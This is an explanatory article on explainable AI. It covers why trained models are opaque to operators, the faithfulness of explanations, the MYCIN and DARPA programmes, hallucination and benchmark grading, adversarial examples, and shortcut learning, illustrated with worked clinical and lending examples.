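# Explainable AI and the opacity of black-box models to operators and researchers

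## What does explainable AI mean, and what makes a model a black box?

Explainable AI is a field of research that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, how an AI system reached its output. Many of the systems that hospitals, banks, courts and armed forces use give answers without such an explanation. For example, a clinician might run a chest X-ray through a diagnostic program and get back only "pneumonia, 87%". She cannot tell which part of the image produced the number, or whether that part was outside the lungs. She also cannot tell whether 87 of every 100 patients with that score had pneumonia, whether the developers' data included patients like hers, or what finding would have lowered the score. If she reads the X-ray differently, she cannot compare the program's reasoning with her own.

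### Models, weights and black boxes

The diagnostic program is a model, which means that its behaviour depends on numbers fitted to data rather than on rules that a person wrote. Developers call these numbers weights. To fit them, developers gather examples with known answers (here, X-rays that radiologists have labelled) and run a training procedure. The procedure starts with random weights, compares the model's output on some examples with the right answers, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this very many times. A feature is any piece of the input that the model can use, such as a patient's age, a blood-pressure reading or a patch of an image.

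A toy model shows what the weights do. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model predicts pneumonia from a patient's age, fever, and crackling sounds in the lungs:

score = −4 + 0.03 × age + 1.6 × fever + 2.2 × crackles

Fever and crackles count as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. For a 70-year-old with both signs, age adds 2.1, fever 1.6 and crackles 2.2. With the model's constant of −4.0, the score is 1.9 and the probability is 87%. A clinician can redo this sum on paper and see that without the crackles the probability would drop to 43%, so she knows how much to doubt the prediction if she isn't sure she heard them.

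A neural network does similar arithmetic many times, in layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result becomes an input to units in the next layer. An image network starts from the brightness of individual pixels and may have millions of weights, while large language models have billions. The output can be the same "87%", but the calculation is too long to do on paper, and a clinician would learn little from working through it.

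People call a model a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it turns one into the other. The label depends on who is looking. The toy formula is a black box to a clinician whose hospital bought it as part of software that hides the calculation, but not to the statistician who fitted it.

### Kinds of explanation

The toy formula is an interpretable model, one simple or structured enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. Belonging to a particular family of models does not make a model interpretable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He separated three things that people may mean when they call a model transparent. Simulatability means that a person can step through the entire calculation in reasonable time.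 Decomposability means that each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning of its own. Algorithmic transparency means that mathematicians can prove how the training procedure behaves, for instance that it always settles on a single solution. A linear model, which like the toy formula only adds up weighted features, has algorithmic transparency at any size, but nobody can simulate one with thousands of features.

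Even a weight that looks meaningful can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. A clinician who looked only at this weight could draw opposite conclusions from two models that both predict well.

When a model is too complicated to read, researchers use post hoc explanations, which are accounts of an output that a separate method or the model itself produces afterwards. These can be sentences, pictures that highlight part of an image, or similar past cases ("this tumour resembles these malignant ones"). A common form, feature attribution, gives each feature a share of the credit for one output. Many post hoc methods don't need access to the model's weights, because they feed the model chosen inputs and observe how the outputs change. They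 can therefore be used on almost any model, but the explanations they produce are separate from the model and may not match it.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes local explanations, which account for one output or a small group of outputs, from global ones, which account for the whole model. The toy formula supplies both, since its weights apply to every patient and the contributions of 2.1, 1.6 and 2.2 explain its output for this one. With a neural network, a local explanation usually doesn't provide a global one. A method may explain reasonably well why one X-ray scored 87% without showing the clinician how the network will score the next.

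Any of these kinds of explanation can fail without the reader noticing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Neither property guarantees the other. They point to systems in which a model produces an output and a second program, trained on explanations that people wrote, generates a sentence to accompany it. These sentences sound like human reasons because the program was trained to imitate them, but nothing in that training ties the sentences to what the model computed.

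Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of a plausible but unfaithful explanation with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. This may be the worst case, since the judge would be better off knowing she had no explanation. People also give each other misleading explanations. Lipton cites reporting on university admissions, where officials attributed decisions to virtues such as "leadership" that often disguised racial or gender discrimination, and he warns against building machines that do the same at scale.

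An explanation can be false and still help its user. In another of Jacovi and Goldberg's examples, a program highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users who trust the better-looking highlights will make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection to the words the model relied on.

Any explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so it probably cannot be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness and ask for which tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe the model's decision process directly and the proxy tests they use instead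 lead to conclusions that vary with the task and the model.

Researchers disagree about terminology as well as measurement. Lipton complained that machine-learning papers routinely called their models interpretable although "interpretability" had no agreed meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, while Phillips and colleagues cite a psychological argument that the two are distinct requirements. Researchers have also called faithfulness "fidelity", "transparency" and "accountability", among other names. When a developer describes a product as explainable, a buyer cannot tell from that word alone whether the model itself is readable, whether a separate program generates explanations of it, or whether anyone has checked those explanations.

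### Three sources of opacity

In a 2016 article, *How the Machine "Thinks"*, Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, gave three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results. The first is secrecy, when a company or government agency withholds the workings to protect a trade advantage or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people are not trained to read code. The third is machine learning itself, because the scale of the models and the way they work do not match the way people reason.

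Publishing a neural network's code would address only the secrecy, and only partly. The code mostly describes how to train and run the network. What the network has learned is in its weights, so a developer who wants to end the secrecy has to release those too, and preferably the training data. Even then, a loan applicant who cannot program would be no better off, and an expert programmer would have a file of several million numbers but still could not say why the network turned the applicant down.

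The people who built the model share that expert's difficulty. A programmer who writes "if the temperature is above 38, add one point" knows what the line is for because she had a purpose in mind before she wrote it. The developers of a trained network choose the data, the layout of the layers and the measure of error, but the training procedure sets the weights. It shifts millions of them at once, each by whatever small amount reduces the error, and nobody decides that a given weight should stand for fever or for the edge of a lung. The developers therefore have no record of what any weight means. Reading a single weight of, say, 0.37 doesn't explain its role, because a unit deep in the network takes its inputs from hundreds of other units whose roles are also undocumented. By experimenting on the trained network, researchers can so far recover only part of this structure.

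Theory does not provide the missing explanation. Lipton noted in 2016 that the methods for training deep networks clearly worked, but that nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem. Even an expert developer with the code, weights and data can be in much the same position as the clinician. They can see that the answer was 87% and test whether such answers tend to be right, but they can't say what produced this one.

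### Who needs an explanation, and of what

An explanation of a loan model can have at least four kinds of reader, who want different things from it. The model's developer wants to find faults and will read a long technical account to do so. The loan officer is an operator, someone who must decide or act on the model's output at work, usually without having built the model. She has a few minutes and needs to know whether to follow a particular recommendation. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused the loan and what would change the decision. A regulator mainly wants to know whether the model's decisions are lawful across thousands of applicants.

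Some of these readers have a legal right to information about the reasoning behind decisions, including automated ones. Phillips and colleagues cite the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and Article 13 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Lipton argues that to contest a decision, a person needs clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims, and a way to get the decision changed if those claims are false. For example, an applicant told "Your file shows three late payments" can use her bank statements to dispute it, while "Your overall profile did not meet our criteria" gives her no specific claim to disprove.

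These interests can also conflict. An explanation that satisfies an applicant may reveal trade secrets, particularly if someone collects and combines many explanations. It may also help people raise their scores without becoming better borrowers. Lipton's example is the debt ratio in a credit score, which a borrower can improve by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount.

In a NIST report, Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for systems that are supposed to be explainable, and they grant that not every system needs to be. The first, "explanation", requires a system to supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. It sets no standard of quality, so even a wrong or unreadable reason would satisfy it. "Meaningful" requires that the intended audience can understand the explanation. "Explanation accuracy", also called faithfulness, requires that the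 explanation correctly reflect how the system produced the output. "Knowledge limits" requires the system to operate only under the conditions its designers intended and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

The accuracy of an explanation is separate from the accuracy of the decision. The clinician's model might be right about the pneumonia while the highlighted patch of lung had no bearing on its output, or wrong about the pneumonia while the highlighting showed exactly what caused the error. The second case is arguably more useful to a clinician. To illustrate knowledge limits, Phillips and colleagues imagine a program that identifies bird species. It should report that it found no bird when shown a photograph of an apple, and that the image is too poor to name the species when the bird is blurred. On its own, the clinician's "87%" meets none of the four principles, because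 it gives no reason for the output and doesn't indicate whether the X-ray was of a kind the model could handle.

Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that the principles are in tension. A full account of a network's processing may be accurate but useless to a nurse, while a sentence she can use will leave out most of the processing. They therefore let the required detail vary with the audience, much as a tornado warning omits the meteorology. In 2021 they knew of no system that could hold a two-way conversation about its own output, with follow-up questions from both sides. Chatbots now do this routinely, which makes plausible explanations easy to produce but does not by itself make them faithful.

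### From MYCIN to the DARPA programme

Early AI systems could explain themselves more easily. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed MYCIN at Stanford University in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. It was an expert system, meaning that its knowledge came from specialists, in the form of about 600 if-then rules. In a simplified later version, one rule runs roughly as follows: if the culture came from blood, the bacterium is rod-shaped and gram-negative (a standard staining result), and the patient has serious burns, then there is weak evidence, 0.4 on a scale that ends at 1, that the bacterium is *Pseudomonas*. When MYCIN asked a physician for information, she could type WHY to see the rule that called for it. She could keep typing WHY to move up the chain of rules, one step at a time, to the program's overall goal. Scott, Clancey and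 colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and non-experts would more readily accept a program that could explain its actions.

MYCIN's explanations were necessarily faithful because they showed the rules the program had run. But when members of the Stanford group reused the explanation facility in GUIDON, a teaching program, they were surprised to find that it helped students very little. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha likewise write that early AI systems in general summarized their inner workings without giving users the understanding they needed, and that the systems were too brittle for the real world.

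Machine learning addressed the brittleness of rule-based systems but removed the rules that people could read. After 2012, when a deep neural network (one with many layers) won a prominent image-recognition contest by a wide margin, the most accurate models were increasingly ones whose workings nobody could follow. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, drew up a programme on this problem in 2015, called for proposals in August 2016 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha write that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people could understand through effective explanations and intended to draw on the psychology of explanation.

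DARPA's programme was for end users. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a slide presentation for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016) listed the questions that existing systems left these users asking, including "Why not something else?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" The programme's stated goal was for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Trusting a system "appropriately" meant knowing when to trust its recommendations and when not to, so an explanation that merely raised users' trust would not have counted as a success.

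DARPA set the work in two situations. In one, an intelligence analyst searches a huge collection of video, images and text using a model that flags items of interest, such as two trucks at a loading site. Many flags are false alarms, and the analyst decides which items to report and which to pursue. In the other, an operator directs an autonomous system, such as a drone, through a series of simulated missions. He receives the explanation in a review after the mission, then decides which tasks to delegate to the system in future. DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, presents the two situations as matching two branches of machine learning to two military needs. They also call for different kinds of explanation. The analyst can use a local explanation of the flagged item in front of her. The drone operator has to predict the system's behaviour on future missions, and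 a local explanation of one turn on one flight will not help him much with that.

In DARPA's explainable AI program, eleven teams built systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The builders could alter deep networks to learn more explainable features, develop interpretable models that performed better, or probe a black box from outside to infer a simpler model that approximated it. All three strategies rested on DARPA's assumption that the most accurate models tend to be the least explainable, but advocates of interpretable models dispute this.

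Evaluators at the Naval Research Laboratory drew up a framework with four conditions for the first round of user tests. Participants would use a team's system with full explanations, partial explanations or none, or they would use a standard state-of-the-art system that had never been made explainable. Comparing a team's system with and without its explanations isolates the effect of the explanations, while comparing it with the standard system also captures any accuracy the team gained or lost by making its model explainable. DARPA had planned to give the teams a common set of problems in the second phase but chose to cover a wider range of subjects instead, so the roughly 12,700 participants in the programme's user studies worked on many different tasks, with many different kinds of explanation.

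## Why do models give false or counterintuitive answers?

Training lowers a model's average error on its data. For the clinician's X-ray model, training checks answers only against the radiologists' labels. It doesn't check whether the model reached those answers in a way a person would recognise. A model can also have a low average error and still fail on rare cases. If 200 of 100,000 training X-rays show a rare condition, a model could miss all of them and add only 0.2 percentage points to its error rate.

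A language model is trained to predict the next word in a text, and its error is larger when it gave less probability to the word that actually came next. The model reduces this error by matching the statistics of the text, but a sentence can match those statistics and still be false.

Language models produce false statements that sound confident, and models that solve very hard problems also get easy ones wrong. A change too small to see can flip an image model's output. Some outputs look wrong to experts but turn out to be right.

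### Confident false answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods of this kind hallucinations. (A model can also give a false account of its own reasoning, which is a separate problem.)

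Kalai and colleagues argue that a model would hallucinate even if its training text contained no errors. They compare writing true statements with an easier task, which is telling true statements from false ones. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the training text half and half with false ones picked at random. A language model can sort them, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Anything above a threshold counts as valid and anything below it as invalid. With the threshold set at 1 divided by the number of possible false statements, Kalai and colleagues prove that

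rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting errors) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. Specifically, δ is the difference between the share of the training text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it.

The proof has two cases. If the model sorts a false statement as valid, it gives that statement a probability above the threshold, so it also writes the statement with at least that probability. If it sorts true statements as invalid, it gives each of them a probability below the threshold. In a calibrated model, statements below the threshold make up the same share of the output as of the training text. The true statements have too little probability to fill that share, so false statements must make up the rest. The factor of 2 appears because half the statements in the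 sorting task are true and half are false.

For example, suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model sorts every date as invalid, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the sorting task, so the error rate on that task is 50%. The formula then gives a false output rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. This matches the actual rate, since 364 of the model's 365 equally likely answers are wrong.

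The result matters because δ tends to be small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. If δ were large, the training procedure could reduce the error just by scaling some probabilities up or down. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums and answer "I don't know" to everything else. But this system would not match the statistics of text, which is what pretraining rewards.

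The argument gives a rough minimum hallucination rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The number of facts that appear once helps estimate how many never appeared, much as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing new species can infer that there are more to find. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because the text repeats it so often.

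Models also give false answers when they are poorly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Language models process text in chunks, here something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1.

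The theory depends on what counts as false. *Innovation* (2026) points out that earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala counts a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the body of documents from which the training text comes. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even a new and correct discovery. The 2025 version avoids this problem by classifying statements directly as valid or erroneous, but it doesn't specify who classifies them.

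### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers refine a model further, partly to reduce hallucination, but the problem persists. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way researchers grade models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. On these tests, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

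Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions to each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is c, a guess earns on average

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. With a target of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A guess with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. With a target of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points.

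The arithmetic shows that current tests reward guessing, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from developers' pursuit of test scores. To find that out, someone would have to train similar models under the two grading rules and compare them, which Kalai and colleagues did not do.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience that penalises guessing. It asks 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of responses that are incorrect, rather than partial answers or refusals, among all those that are not fully correct.

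The rates differ widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), from November, gives 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Astra also had the second-highest share of correct answers among all models, so a model can know a lot and still guess often.

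The 59% is the share of false answers among the questions a model got wrong or declined, not among all the answers it gave. Suppose, with invented figures, that model A gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 8. Its hallucination rate is 12/20, or 60%. Model B gets 40 right, gets 12 wrong and declines 48, for a rate of 12/60, or 20%. Both gave 12 false answers, but model A's answers are more reliable, because 13% of them were false, against 23% of model B's. The rate is a better measure of how a model handles questions it can't answer correctly than of how far to trust a given answer.

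Measured hallucination rates have changed quickly. At the benchmark's launch, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 got 39% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm removed questions that had become too easy in October, so the later rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is not evidence of a rise. Incentives may be shifting too, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the firm's overall ranking of models and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%.

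### Failures on easy inputs

People expect a system that can do hard things to do easy ones, because that is usually true of people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested this expectation on 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, using 544 questions that need no expertise. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

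The questions come in 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as names or layout. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

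Some of that drop occurs because small error rates add up over 16 attempts. With an error rate of about 2%, Astra would have got only about 70% of the groups entirely right if its errors had fallen at random. It did much better because its errors clustered on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

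Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from an earlier panel had got it wrong, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd, so these numbers don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. The human participants, working alone with pen and paper, got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try score.

People and models are less accurate on different kinds of questions. Across the larger pool of candidate questions, people were most accurate on questions about images and least accurate on mathematical and symbolic ones. The order was reversed for the models, which scored 98% on the mathematical questions and 83% on those about images. When a clinician judges that a case is easy, her judgment reflects what is easy for her colleagues, and the model may be more likely to get that case wrong.

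About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. An AI model assigned these labels, so the figure is approximate, though labels from a second model gave 72%. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with images than with symbols. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its score for consistent answers rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical questions but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, which resembles the shortcuts that image models learn.

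*HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual questions that people can solve, was harder for the models. The best of the eight models tested got 65.6% of its 2,876 questions right when allowed three tries at each.

An operator may learn less than she expects from testing a model on a similar case. Reviewers checked that four spatial questions had the same logic and a clear answer, yet 15 of 18 models failed the same one. That question produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three together produced only 11.

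### Changes too small to see

Researchers have known since 2013 that they can flip an image model's output with a change nobody would notice. They call the altered image an adversarial example. To make one, they run much the same calculation as in training, but hold the weights fixed and adjust the image. For each pixel, they work out whether brightening or darkening it would push the output towards the wrong answer, then change it slightly in that direction.

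Tiny changes can have a large effect because there are many of them. A simple model might multiply each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. Suppose an X-ray gets a score of 1.9, which the formula from the previous section turns into an 87% probability of pneumonia. If every pixel then shifts by 0.02 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, always in the direction that lowers the score, each shift changes the score by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2, to −0.1. The probability drops to 48%, although the X-ray looks the same to a radiologist.

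*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples come from real patterns in the data, whereas many early explanations treated them as bugs in the network. Images contain "robust" features, such as the shape of an ear, that survive small changes. They also contain "non-robust" features, which people cannot see and which predict the right answer well but can be erased or reversed by a tiny change. A model uses both because both lower its average error.

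"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) draws its best evidence from an unusual training set. Ilyas and colleagues altered each image imperceptibly until a model put it in a different class, then relabelled it with that class, so a picture that anyone would call a dog might be labelled "cat". A new model trained only on these seemingly mislabelled pictures classified ordinary, unaltered images far better than chance, so the invisible changes must have contained something that is also true of real cats. In a companion experiment, they removed the non-robust features, which are predictive patterns that such small changes can alter. A model trained on the resulting images in the ordinary way was harder to fool.

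Later work has narrowed this account. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggested that many non-robust features are tied to things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reasoned that if non-robust features were as useful as ordinary ones, models should be able to learn from them under other training methods too, but found that they mostly lost their value there. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argued that the 2019 theory covers only some adversarial examples, and that others are bugs that exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights and use no feature of the data.

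If a model relied on a non-robust feature, a faithful explanation would have to identify something that people cannot see, while a plausible one would probably cite a visible feature, such as an ear. If the cause is a blind spot in the model's weights, the image contains no evidence for an explanation to cite.

### Answers that look wrong and are right

Models can also discover patterns that people have missed. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for chess concepts unknown to human players. They looked for patterns of internal activity that separated the sequences of moves AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected, and kept a concept only if they could teach it to another program.

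The researchers then tested the concepts on four of the world's top grandmasters. Each player first solved positions that illustrated a concept, then saw the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and finally tried new positions of the same kind. All four improved, though the group was small and some of the gain could have come from practice. Still, the players were able to learn something from moves that had puzzled them.

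Counterintuitive results are unusually easy to trust in chess, because AlphaZero wins its games and a grandmaster who doubts a move can play it out. Mathematics has a similar safeguard. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In that work, a separate program can check every step of a proof, so people can accept the proof even if its argument seems unnatural to them.

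### What surprise tells an operator

The clinician usually has no such check. If the model reports pneumonia in an X-ray that looks clear to her, it may have invented a finding, failed at something easy, reacted to a quirk of the image that she can't see, or picked up a real sign that she missed. The output looks the same in all four cases. The wording of an answer may not help much either. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt in 39% of the cases they failed, and OpenAI's in 7%. But the researchers did not count how often the models expressed doubt when they were right, so it is unclear whether doubt indicates error.

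Suppose that, out of 1,000 X-rays, a clinician alone would get 900 right and a model would get 930 right, and that they disagree on 110. The model is right in 70 of those disagreements and the clinician in 40. If she always overrules the model, she gets 900 right. If she always accepts the model's answer, she gets 930 right, but she also accepts its mistakes in the 40 disagreements where she was right. To do better, she has to tell which disagreements the model is right about, and if she could do that perfectly, she would get 970 right. She can't use her surprise to tell, because the model's answer surprised her in all 110 cases. An explanation could help if it looked different when the model was wrong.

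## Why do models learn shortcuts?

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on a model's training data and on ordinary tests but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the objects' positions instead of their shapes.

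People would normally tell the stars from the moons by shape, but other rules fit the training pictures equally well. The network could use position, or it could count white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the pictures or their labels indicated which rule its developers intended.

### Why ordinary tests miss shortcuts

Developers usually test a model on examples set aside at random from the same collection as the training data. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training examples, but it doesn't reveal a shortcut, because the shortcut is just as common in the test examples. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes this point in a study of fake-news and sarcasm detectors that relied on text length.

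Suppose a hospital has X-rays of 500 patients with pneumonia and 500 without. Its staff use a portable scanner for the sickest patients, which prints a marker in the corner of each image. The marker appears on 450 of the pneumonia X-rays and 50 of the others, so a model that relies on the marker is right 90% of the time. A cloudy patch in the lung, a real sign of the disease, appears on 400 of the pneumonia X-rays and 100 of the others, so a model that relies on the patch is right 80% of the time.

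On test X-rays from the same hospital, the marker model again scores about 90% and the patch model about 80%. A developer who compares the scores will choose the marker model. At a second hospital, every scanner prints the marker, so it carries no information. The marker model predicts pneumonia for every patient there, so it scores 50% if half of them have it, while the patch model still scores 80%.

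A model that made the best possible use of both clues at the first hospital would score the same as the marker model, 90% there and 50% at the second hospital. If the two clues err independently, the marker is right in 69% of the cases where they disagree. The best policy at the first hospital is therefore to follow the marker every time, but with less confidence when there is no patch to support it.

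### Easy patterns come first

In the hospital example, the marker is the more accurate clue, but networks may also rely on a clue because it is easier to learn. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to give the right answer. Every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph for another did not change the result. Larger networks and several standard remedies made no difference.

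*Gradient Starvation* (2020) offers an explanation. Training changes the weights more when the error is larger, so once the network has learned one pattern quickly, less error remains to make it learn the others. At the start of training, the hospital's model might give every X-ray a 50% chance of pneumonia, which makes the average error 0.5. Once it has learned the marker, it gives the right answer a probability of 90% in nine cases out of ten and 10% in the tenth. The average error is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the training signal for learning the cloudy patch is only about a third as strong as at the start. In Shah's experiment the digit was never wrong, so the signal for learning about cars and trucks fell almost to zero.

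A network with very many weights can also remove the remaining error without learning the patch. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), such a network may memorise the training examples that the shortcut gets wrong, which here would be 100 X-rays.

More data helps only under some conditions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest message that contains both a rule and the corrections needed to recover every label. A complicated rule takes longer to write down but needs fewer corrections, and this advantage grows with the number of examples. Suppose a rule for recognising cloudy patches takes 10,000 bits more to write down than a rule for recognising the marker. If using the patch as well as the marker shortens the corrections by about 0.1 bits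 per X-ray, the whole message becomes shorter only after roughly 95,000 X-rays. In the paper's experiments on a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched from simple to complex features in much the same way. But even a model that had learned both clues would still follow the marker whenever they disagreed, so more X-rays from the same hospital would not make it safe at the second one.

The preference for simple patterns isn't always harmful. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), a common training procedure that strongly favors them did better than a newer one when a misleading pixel in the image was faint, but worse when the pixel was bright.

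### Equal scores, different models

Sometimes more than one rule fits the training data and the test equally well. If the marker and the patch were each right 90% of the time, a model could use either and get the same score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary tests. Details that seem unimportant, such as the random numbers that set the starting weights, then determine which of these models the developers get.

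To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Any two of the networks disagreed on about 25% of ordinary images and on 51% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings.

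D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in medical models. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease performed similarly on images from the types of camera in their training data, but their performance varied more on images from a new type. Ten models for skin conditions differed in accuracy on one darker skin type by more than chance would easily explain, though the researchers call that result exploratory. A hospital's retrained model may therefore behave differently from the old version even if its test score has not changed, and a faithful explanation of the old version may not apply to the new one.

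### Cases from the 1990s to 2020

One of the best-known cases dates from the mid-1990s, when a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that this was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent patients with asthma home.

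The project's most accurate model was a neural network. The team assumed that it had learned the asthma pattern too, and rejected it because they could not tell what else it had learned. Nobody established what it had learned, but the worry was reasonable. Two decades later, a model that people could read, trained on records of about 14,000 of these patients, again linked asthma to lower risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

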